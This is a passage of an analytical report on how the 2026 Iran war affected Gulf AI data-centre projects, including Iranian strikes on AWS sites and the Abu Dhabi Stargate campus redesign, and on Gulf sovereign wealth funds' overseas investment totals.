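American technology companies also had to decide whether to keep building data centres in the Gulf. The UAE's statement of 11 March covered only part of what they needed to know, because it was about the country's own investment plans. Abu Dhabi could keep every promise to invest and still be unable to protect a data centre. Building one is also harder to reverse than buying listed shares, which can be sold within days, because a data centre can't be moved.

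### The strikes on Amazon

On 1 March, the second day of the war, Iranian drones struck data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Soliman counts two damaged sites in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (2026). CSIS and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), both give three, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Haranas reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) that AWS described structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting.

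The strikes disrupted banking, payments and consumer services. AWS advised customers to consider moving their programs and data out of the Middle East. Soliman says the strikes were the first military action to interrupt a big American technology company's services.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the attack and said it had targeted Amazon for supporting the US military. Joseph Farsakh writes in the CSIS article that AWS systems that served Gulf banks were also processing targeting data for American operations. If so, a company's contracts with the Pentagon can turn its civilian data centres abroad into targets, and the host government has no say in those contracts.

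Iran also published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel. It included facilities of AWS, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir.

In April, Winston Ma played down the damage, writing that only three of the Gulf's 233 data centres had suffered any and that the operators had rerouted the work. But that count gives equal weight to a small server hall and a site that half a country's banks rely on. In July, satellite images showed further damage, at two Amazon data centres in Bahrain, after Iran announced missile strikes on them, according to a Bloomberg report that Al-Eqtisadiah published in Arabic.

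On 15 September AWS said it could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its three UAE availability zones (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026). Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers had permanently lost data. Most customers had been able to restart elsewhere from backups or copies they could still reach.

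An availability zone is a group of data centres with its own power supply, so that a fire or power cut in one zone does not stop the others. This works well against accidents, which rarely hit several zones at once, but an enemy can attack several on purpose. In Bahrain, damage to more than one zone put the whole AWS region out of service. Customers who kept a copy of their data in another country were much safer. Banks and government bodies that must keep their data in the country may not have that option.

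Amazon stayed in the Gulf, saying it was replacing the damaged equipment and would give an update "in the coming months". Around the same time, it promised up to 50 megawatts of capacity in Saudi Arabia's first AI zone by 2028. The commitment is small and the date distant, but Amazon had stronger reasons to leave than any other American company.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

Statements of support cost a company almost nothing, so they are weak evidence about a project. Construction is better evidence, though a Gulf partner may be paying for it. Chips are better still if the American company owns them, because they are expensive and it could use them elsewhere. Insurance terms would be especially useful because insurers must price the risk of a strike, but G42, OpenAI and Microsoft did not mention insurance in the statements discussed here.

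The largest project is a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the UAE and US presidents unveiled during Trump's visit in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a one-gigawatt first phase and a leading role for G42, an Emirati AI company that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed controls. G42 is building the first phase, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. It will cost $30 billion. At the same cost per gigawatt, the whole campus would cost $150 billion.

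The campus is also tied to the UAE's investments in the United States. In return for access to Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres. Abu Dhabi therefore had a reason to keep investing there even if the war strained its budget.

In April, Iran's armed forces issued a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked by Iran during the war. The campus would be a tempting target anywhere, but at this location it could also be hit by a missile meant for the base.

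Six unnamed people told Reuters that by September the UAE was revising the plan. Four of them said the campus would probably become a network of data centres around the country. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. They were also adding air defences to the design. The Straits Times reported that the first phase would go ahead with some extra protection, and that Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or timetable.

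G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that the details were "subject to continuous review". This is consistent with the Reuters report, in which two of the sources also expected the first phase to continue. OpenAI reported "good progress" without mentioning the design. Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco did not respond, and SoftBank declined to comment.

A network of smaller sites would be harder to destroy but less useful for training large AI models, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, which is much easier inside one campus. The work of answering users' questions is easier to split between sites. The UAE would also have more places to defend.

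Reuters' sources said that Emirati officials began reviewing their AI infrastructure plans soon after Iran's first attacks. This review may already have been under way when the UAE's foreign ministry said that investment plans had not changed. But it concerned where and how to build at home, not what the funds would buy or sell abroad, so it does not establish that the UAE was one of the three states in the March review.

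The schedule for the first 200 megawatts has barely changed. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase should start operating before the end of the year. In September Khazna, the G42-backed developer building the site, was still aiming for the fourth quarter and said it had seen no drop in customers' demand or confidence. In late October G42 expected the 200 megawatts in 2026 but had given no exact date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Meeting that deadline during a war would be an achievement, but 200 megawatts is only 4 percent of the planned campus.

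Most of the evidence about chips concerns permission to buy them. During 2026 the Trump administration eased its export rules so that G42 and certain other companies could buy advanced AI chips without seeking US government approval each time. This removes an obstacle, but it does not show how many chips have reached the campus.

OpenAI stayed on friendly terms with Abu Dhabi, signing agreements there in early November on energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Funds in the region were reportedly discussing taking part in its next financing round, of $20 billion to $30 billion, which gave OpenAI another reason to be polite about Abu Dhabi. It had cut back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad, so its continued interest in the Abu Dhabi site is some evidence of commitment.

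### Microsoft's $15.2 billion in the UAE

Microsoft appears to have put more of its own money into the UAE than OpenAI has. In November 2025 Microsoft published a breakdown of its spending there and stressed that it was not raising the money in the UAE.

| Billion dollars | 2023 to 2025 | 2026 to 2029 (planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in G42 | 1.5 | None listed |
| Data centres and other capital spending | 4.6 | 5.5 |
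| Local running costs and cost of goods sold | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Total | 7.3 | 7.9 |

Almost half the programme was therefore complete before the war. Microsoft had also planned to spend slightly less each year, about $1.4 billion ($5.5 billion over four years), down from at least $1.5 billion.

It had chips in the country too. Under its earlier export licences Microsoft had built up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips in the UAE. In September 2025 it received licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. The first figure is for chips already there, while the second is for chips Microsoft was allowed to ship. Khazna was also adding 200 megawatts of capacity for Microsoft by 2026, according to Nukta's *Microsoft boosts UAE footprint*. (This appears to be separate from the 200 megawatts at the campus, despite the same developer and the same size.)

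In September 2026 Microsoft announced that it would invest more than $10 billion in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company was sustaining all its pre-war plans and "in fact adding to them", according to Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026). He would not break the total down by country or project, partly for security reasons, which is understandable for a company on Iran's list. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much of the investment is new.

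If Microsoft was spending its planned $7.9 billion evenly, it had about $6.4 billion left for the UAE by late September. That would leave at least $3.6 billion of the $10 billion for the other three countries and any extra spending in the UAE. Some of that was probably not new either, because Microsoft was already preparing a group of data centres in eastern Saudi Arabia, which it said would open in November 2026. This estimate also assumes that both totals count the same kinds of spending.

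Warner (2026), in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*, called Microsoft's announcement a vote of confidence, though a tiny one next to global AI spending. The $10 billion comes to $2.5 billion a year over four years, while Amazon alone planned to spend $220 billion in 2026. The announcement is still more convincing than most of the other assurances because Microsoft was risking its own money, had seen what happened to Amazon and spoke after the truce had collapsed.

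Microsoft also changed what it was buying, and plans to spend more than $400 million on undersea and overland cables across the Middle East by 2030, partly as backup connections. Many of the Gulf's existing undersea cables pass through the Red Sea or the Strait of Hormuz, where fighting could cut them even if no data centre were hit.

### Brookfield's venture with QIA

Ma, Soliman and Farsakh all treat Brookfield's confirmation of its $20 billion venture with QIA as a sign of confidence. Because they are citing the same piece of evidence, their agreement does not make it stronger.

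Ma says Brookfield gave the confirmation about a week after the strikes, when it could hardly have known how long the war would last or what insurance would cost. Few investors would abandon a venture of that size after one week, and doing so would have offended QIA. None of the three writers mentions a building site, a construction date or a chip order for the venture, so the confirmation counts as a statement of support.

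### Whether the strikes deterred investment

Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, argued in May that Iran had tried to frighten global investors and failed. He thought the Gulf still had three advantages: governments willing to spend $30 billion to $50 billion on a gigawatt of computing, cheap energy, and proximity to users in South Asia, East Africa and the eastern Mediterranean. He added that threats often make governments invest more in an industry, as Taiwan did with computer chips.

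The argument about location is probably the weakest. By Soliman's figures, a signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast. A chatbot often takes several seconds to write its answer, so most users would not notice the difference, though it could matter in a live conversation with an AI system. A company could also serve Indian users from India.

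Soliman also thought that defending data centres was "eminently feasible". Up to 6 May, by his figures, 253 of Iran's 5,208 drones and 150 of its 2,201 ballistic missiles got through. That is about 5 percent of the drones, which sounds reassuring for a city but less so for one very valuable building. If each drone independently has a 5 percent chance, then:

chance that at least one of 14 drones gets through = 1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51 percent

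A data centre with its own air defences should intercept a larger share of drones than this, and a drone that gets through may still miss. But Iran used thousands of drones, so it could easily have aimed 14 at one site.

Farsakh was more worried about company boards. He asked how a board could justify a ten-year commitment to a place under threat from missiles and drones, and how projects this large would be insured against war. The length matters because small yearly risks add up. If the chance of a serious strike were 2 percent each year, the chance of at least one over ten years would be about 18 percent.

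In a hypothetical case, a serious strike would destroy half of a $30 billion cluster. At a 2 percent yearly risk, the expected loss would be $300 million a year, and an insurer would charge more than that. If the cluster drew one gigawatt all year, it would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so electricity 3 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper than elsewhere would save the company about $263 million, almost enough to cover the expected loss. At a 5 percent yearly risk, the expected loss would be $750 million a year, and the company would do better to build elsewhere.

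Soliman and Farsakh could therefore agree on every advantage of the Gulf and still disagree about building there, because they expected different numbers of strikes. They were also mostly discussing different groups. Soliman was describing Gulf governments, and he accepted that American cloud companies had been largely silent and some were waiting. Farsakh expected Gulf governments to seek more independence from Washington but did not think this would redirect their technology investments.

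The record up to November mostly supports Soliman on work that companies had already planned. The first phase in Abu Dhabi continued, and Microsoft and Amazon promised more capacity in the region. In October, Saudi Arabia's Humain added 84 megawatts to its plans with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). A speaker at a forum in June predicted that big companies "aren't going to walk away" (Combs, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, 2026), and none of the main partners has done so so far.

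Farsakh asked about new long-term commitments, but most of these projects began before the war. The remaining four gigawatts in Abu Dhabi are a much better test, and the UAE is redesigning that part of the campus. Soliman had recommended in May that governments avoid concentrating so much computing in one place, so he could reasonably see the redesign as good planning. But the redesign also means that the strikes changed the largest AI project in the Gulf, though they did not stop it.

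An adviser to data centre operators in the region told Bloomberg in September that the war had not deterred local investors. He said some international investors were carrying on much as before, while others preferred to wait. One large private equity group was looking for Gulf data centres to buy and resell at a higher price.

In April, Ma wrote that the Gulf's AI plans had passed their "first major stress test". By September he was more cautious, telling Bloomberg that Gulf governments were still committed to building, but that Western cloud companies would probably spread their data centres more widely to reduce their risk. He warned that without long-term commitments from those companies, the Gulf's giant projects could end up as expensive buildings with no servers.

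Even if American companies stay in the Gulf, that is limited evidence that they consider the region safe. Soliman notes that under many of the agreements the Gulf state supplies the capital, which greatly reduces what the American partner can lose. Those projects depend on Gulf budgets as well as on air defences, so the UAE's assurance that its investment plans were unchanged mattered more to them than to an AI company in San Francisco that could raise money elsewhere.

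## What Gulf sovereign funds spent after the reports

If the March review had led to large cuts, the funds would eventually have made fewer or smaller deals. Global SWF keeps the main count of those deals, and none of its 2026 totals shows a collapse. The totals are easy to misread because they cover different periods and different sets of funds.

| Period | Investors counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
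| January to September 2025 | State investors across the Middle East and North Africa, 97 deals | $56.3 billion |
| All of 2025 | Seven Gulf funds | $126 billion |
| January to March 2026 | PIF, Mubadala, QIA | Almost $25 billion |
| March to May 2026 | ADIA, L'imad, Mubadala, PIF, QIA | Almost $26 billion |
| January to June 2026 | Gulf sovereign funds, 108 deals | $53.9 billion |
| January to September 2026 | Mubadala alone | $26.2 billion |
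| All of 2026, as forecast in October | Gulf sovereign funds | $136 billion |

The 2025 figures come from Arab News' *Gulf funds lead global deals as MENA sovereign assets head to $8.8tn* (2025) and The Star's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (2026). Most of the later figures come from Semafor's *War or peace Gulf wealth funds keep investing*, *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war* (2026) and *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026). The forecast is from Martin's *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (2026). Martin gives Mubadala's $26.2 billion as its total "so far this year", and Al-Ittihad's *26.2 مليار دولار صفقات استحواذ «مبادلة» في التسعة أشهر الأولى من 2026* (2026) specifies nine months.

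The first-quarter and March-to-May totals add up to about $51 billion, which is close to the first-half figure only by coincidence. The sum counts March twice, omits June, and leaves out whatever ADIA and L'imad spent in January and February.

*29 26 مليار دولار استثمارات الخليج بالتكنولوجيا* (2026), a November article in the Kuwaiti newspaper Al-Anba, reports that Gulf sovereign funds invested about $29.26 billion in technology and digital infrastructure in the first ten months of 2026. The first-half total presumably includes many of the same deals.

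### The pace of each fund

Global SWF found in June that the five biggest spenders had invested faster since the war began than they had on average over the previous five years, with "no sign of slowdown (yet)". But Gulf funds invested far more in 2025 than they used to, so that year is a higher baseline. The next table compares the 2025 totals in EnterpriseAM's *PIF takes the sovereign investor crown* with the wartime figures The National published, all in billions of dollars.

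| Fund | 2025 | Average quarter in 2025 | March to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIF | 36.2 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Mubadala | 32.7 | 8.2 | 5.9 |
| QIA | 16.6 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| ADIA | 12.9 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| ADQ in 2025, L'imad in 2026 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| All five | 109.3 | 27.3 | 25.4 |

On this comparison, the funds slowed by about 7 percent, but a single deal dominates each of PIF's figures. Electronic Arts made up $29 billion, or about 80 percent, of its 2025 total, and the games maker Moonton made up $6 billion of the $8.5 billion for March to May. Without those two deals, the five funds' investment changed little, from an average of $20.1 billion a quarter in 2025 to $19.4 billion in the first three months of the war.

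QIA, whose owner, Qatar, had lost most of its gas income, was the only one of the five funds that Global SWF described as slowing. Its investment fell by about $2 billion a quarter from an implied five-year average of roughly $5.5 billion, a drop of more than a third. The drop from 2025 was only 17 percent, because QIA had already slowed before the war.

Diego López of Global SWF suggested in April that ADIA might slow its private investments to help the government's budget. ADIA instead invested about 50% more than in an average quarter of 2025. KIA, the other fund he mentioned, is not among the five funds, so these figures don't show whether he was right about it.

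Mubadala's figures matter most for the UAE's statement. It invested less than usual from March to May, but then caught up. It invested $11 billion in the third quarter, about a third more than its 2025 quarterly average, which raised its total for the year from $15.2 billion at the end of June to $26.2 billion at the end of September. At the pace of those nine months, it would invest $35 billion in 2026 and beat its 2025 record. Unlike the spring deals, the third-quarter deals came long enough after the first air strikes, four to seven months, for Mubadala to have changed its plans.

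Rahman (2026), in *Mubadala to maintain annual investment of $39bn with Asia in focus*, reported in October that Mubadala would keep investing $39 billion a year. If it invested roughly that much in 2025, Global SWF's count of $32.7 billion missed about a sixth of the total, since Global SWF can only count the deals it knows about.

### The American share

Almost half of the money in the first half of 2026 went to the United States, and Martin reported nearly the same share in October. Salaam Gateway's *Abu Dhabi dominates MENA sovereign wealth fund spending* put the American share at just over a third for the first nine months of 2025, using a slightly wider group of investors. These figures show no sign of Gulf governments punishing Washington for the war. Semafor argued in April that they had little choice, because no other country had companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to invest in.

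Gulf funds can favour the United States and still fall far short of their governments' pledges. If almost half of the forecast $136 billion goes to the United States, all the Gulf funds together will invest less than $68 billion there in 2026. The UAE's pledge alone works out at $140 billion a year if it means new money, and QIA's at another $50 billion.

China was a distant second, with 17 percent of the first-half total, or about $9 billion. PIF's purchase of Moonton accounts for roughly two thirds of that, so the Chinese share is a poor measure of the other funds' investment there. Semafor wrote that the Moonton deal had pushed emerging markets ahead of developed ones between March and May, but the fund-by-fund figures in The National add up to $11 billion for emerging markets and $14.4 billion for developed ones.

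Fitzgerald (2026), in *Mubadala commits 44% of portfolio to US interests*, reported in August that the fund had more than 80 direct investments in the United States. The 44 percent is the US share of everything Mubadala owns, built up over many years, rather than a new commitment. On assets of $385 billion at the end of 2025, it would be about $169 billion. The October plan to invest more in China, India, Japan and South Korea could slowly lower that percentage without Mubadala selling any American assets.

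### From $54 billion to $136 billion

To reach $136 billion for the year, the funds would have to invest about $82 billion in the second half, about 50 percent more than in the first. The 2025 count rose even faster, from $56.3 billion after nine months to $126 billion by the end of the year, although the later figure covers fewer investors. The Electronic Arts deal accounts for about 40 percent of that increase. PIF agreed to it in late September 2025, probably too late for the nine-month count.

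Paramount Skydance's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, which PIF, QIA and L'imad agreed to back with $24 billion, is the obvious candidate for a similar role in 2026. However, the first-half total of $53.9 billion cannot include all of that money as a single entry. Mubadala, which is not part of the deal, accounted for $15.2 billion of the total. The other four funds invested $19.5 billion from March to May and about $19 billion in the rest of the half, and both amounts are less than $24 billion.

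If the whole sum falls in the second half, the forecast needs no further surge:

| Possible part of the second-half total | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Paramount | 24 |
| Mubadala, at its third-quarter pace | 22 |
| PIF's theme park deal in France | 7 |
| ADIA, L'imad, QIA and the rest of PIF, at their March to May pace without Moonton | 27 |
| Total | 80 |

This is a reconstruction, not Global SWF's own breakdown, and because the inputs are rough, its close match to $82 billion may be partly luck. Global SWF may count the theme parks over several years or not at all, and the table leaves out Kuwait and Dubai. Still, it shows that the forecast depends heavily on Paramount and the theme parks. Without those two deals, the forecast implies about $51 billion of other investment in the second half, slightly less than the total for the first.

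Part of the jump may come from a change in what Global SWF counts. Martin wrote that $136 billion would make 2026 the second-busiest year on record, but The Star called the $126 billion of 2025 a "historical maximum". Both statements can be right only if Global SWF has since raised its 2025 figure by more than $10 billion, either because it found more deals or because it now includes more investors. A wider count would also raise the 2026 forecast, even if no fund spent more.

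Published totals for 2025 already differed. Salaam Gateway's *Gulf SWFs capture 43% of global deal activity in 2025* gives $119 billion and lists six funds, while EnterpriseAM's figures for the same six add up to $115.8 billion. Trackers also use different methods. In *Spreading the wealth*, the law firm White & Case counted $145.9 billion of acquisitions linked to sovereign funds worldwide by 11 December 2025 and listed Electronic Arts at its full price of $55 billion. Global SWF counted only PIF's share, about half of that.

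### Unpaid deals, sales and delays

Semafor wrote that the funds had "invested" $53.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while Zawya's *UAE’s Mubadala tops wealth funds with $15.2bln invested in H1 2026* and Khan (2026), in *Gulf sovereign funds defy war uncertainty with record first-half investments*, both used "committed" for the same figure. "Committed" is safer, since a fund can agree to a deal months before it pays. The Electronic Arts deal, the biggest of 2025, was counted in that year's total, but in March 2026 Reuters' commentators were still discussing whether PIF could pull out. Much of the cash for it must therefore have left Saudi Arabia in 2026, when the government's income was least certain.

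A count of purchases also leaves out sales. PIF was the world's biggest sovereign dealmaker in 2025, but its US-listed holdings shrank by about $14 billion that year, and its new deals other than Electronic Arts came to only about $7 billion. If most of the $14 billion came from sales, PIF may have been a net seller in cash terms in 2025.

There is little evidence about sales in 2026. PIF's largest known sales were of Saudi assets to Saudi buyers, and Arab Center Washington DC saw no rapid sell-off in the spring. An unnamed industry source told Drop Site News in late March that sales were inevitable but would happen quietly: "I don't think it will be obvious." This prediction is almost impossible to disprove, because a lack of visible sales is consistent with it. It is less convincing because the funds kept buying.

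Delays are even harder to see. Semafor reported in April that Karen Young of Columbia University expected funds to "take longer to make allocation decisions" while defence and rebuilding came first. Outsiders won't notice a fund taking nine months over a decision instead of six unless it does so with many deals at once. QIA's slower spring might reflect such delays, or QIA might just have found less to buy.

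The totals also understate Gulf investment abroad, because they cover state funds but not the private companies of ruling families. In April a firm led by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed bought most of a British hospitality group that includes the restaurant chain The Ivy, reportedly valued at more than £1 billion. The purchase is relevant to measuring Abu Dhabi's interest in foreign assets, though it isn't evidence of what the state funds did.

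Wael Younan of the American asset manager TCW said at a Semafor event in June that the funds "did not step back", according to *Gulf bosses optimistic over post war rebound*. The deal totals support him, but his job is to manage relations with sovereign funds, so he was unlikely to say otherwise in public.

### Money kept at home

In March, DW expected the war to bring Gulf spending closer to home. Deal totals for the first half of 2026 provide little evidence of that shift. The United States and China together received almost two thirds of the money, leaving a little over a third for Europe, the Gulf and everywhere else. Europe and domestic deals alone had accounted for 44 percent in the first nine months of 2025, so the domestic share could have grown only if Europe's had fallen steeply.

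But a lot of domestic spending never becomes a deal. If PIF pays a contractor to build a port it already owns, Global SWF has no purchase to record. Cuts to that kind of spending don't appear in its deal data either. Drop Site News reported that PIF announced a 15 percent reduction in capital investment at a conference in late March. About four fifths of PIF's portfolio is in Saudi Arabia, so most of that cut probably fell on projects inside the kingdom, even as the fund bought companies abroad.

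L'imad made the clearest shift toward domestic investment. According to AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds*, it planned to invest billions in port infrastructure outside the Strait of Hormuz. In August it offered to buy out the other shareholders of AD Ports, an Abu Dhabi port operator, at a price that valued the whole company at $8.66 billion, and it ended up with 98.5 percent. The purchase itself adds no docks, but it lets L'imad spend on them later without having to persuade shareholders who want dividends.

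In May, L'imad also announced a $30 billion venture with BlackRock's infrastructure business and Temasek, a Singaporean state investor, to invest in energy, transport and logistics in the Middle East and Central Asia. Global SWF put L'imad's total for March to May at $2.6 billion, so it evidently did not count the full $30 billion. That was sensible, because the $30 billion was a target for several partners, who had yet to choose most of the projects.

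Robert Mogielnicki, who wrote the AGSI analysis in October, argued that the funds' growing domestic role began before the war and was "far from clear cut". ADIA, the UAE's largest fund, is the main exception. It has almost no domestic investments, so using it to rebuild the economy would mean changing its purpose. PIF, at the other extreme, could take on more infrastructure or defence work without such a change.

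By November, Gulf governments were also opening more infrastructure projects to foreign investors, and American firms were looking for ways to invest, according to TradeArabia's *Blackstone and Pimco target Gulf’s multibillion-dollar buildout*. When foreign investors finance these projects, Gulf funds have more money for other things, including deals abroad.

### The Paramount takeover

Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery announced their merger on 27 February 2026, the day before the war began. The three Gulf funds had promised about 22 percent of the price of nearly $111 billion.

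About a month later, Drop Site News' *Gulf Funds Are Recalibrating American Investments, Including Backing for Paramount Merger* reported doubts, mostly in Qatar. QIA's board had postponed a meeting and was about to reconvene. An industry source familiar with the discussions said that "from a purely, purely numbers perspective, you have to look at this again". Paramount declined to comment, and none of the funds responded.

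The source did not expect QIA to withdraw on its own, because Washington and Israel would take that as a political attack. "It's a Saudi decision," the source said, since the deal needed all three investors unless Paramount could find others in Asia. The source expected Qatar to stay in if Saudi Arabia did, and to "delay, delay, delay" if Saudi Arabia hesitated, while everyone kept saying they were committed.

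The article relies heavily on one unnamed person, and it wrongly states that the Financial Times had named all four states in its report on the review. Its headline describes a recalibration, yet both the industry source and a Qatari source thought the deal would probably go through. The industry source added that another month or more of war might change that, but the ceasefire came less than two weeks later.

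Shareholders approved the takeover in April. On 2 June Hancock (2026) wrote in Fortune that it was due to close between July and September if regulators agreed. More than three months after the announcement, she still described L'imad as "looking to" commit the money with its partners. By the autumn The Economist listed Paramount among PIF's three big American stakes, which suggests that Saudi Arabia had stayed in the deal. If the source was right, Qatar would have stayed too. Neither article confirms that the takeover closed on schedule or that QIA and L'imad paid their shares.

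Paramount was always one of the least likely deals for a Gulf fund to drop, because leaving would have annoyed Trump's allies and embarrassed the other two funds. If QIA's board wanted to save money, it could more easily keep its place in the takeover and sign fewer new deals elsewhere, which is consistent with its slower pace from March to May.
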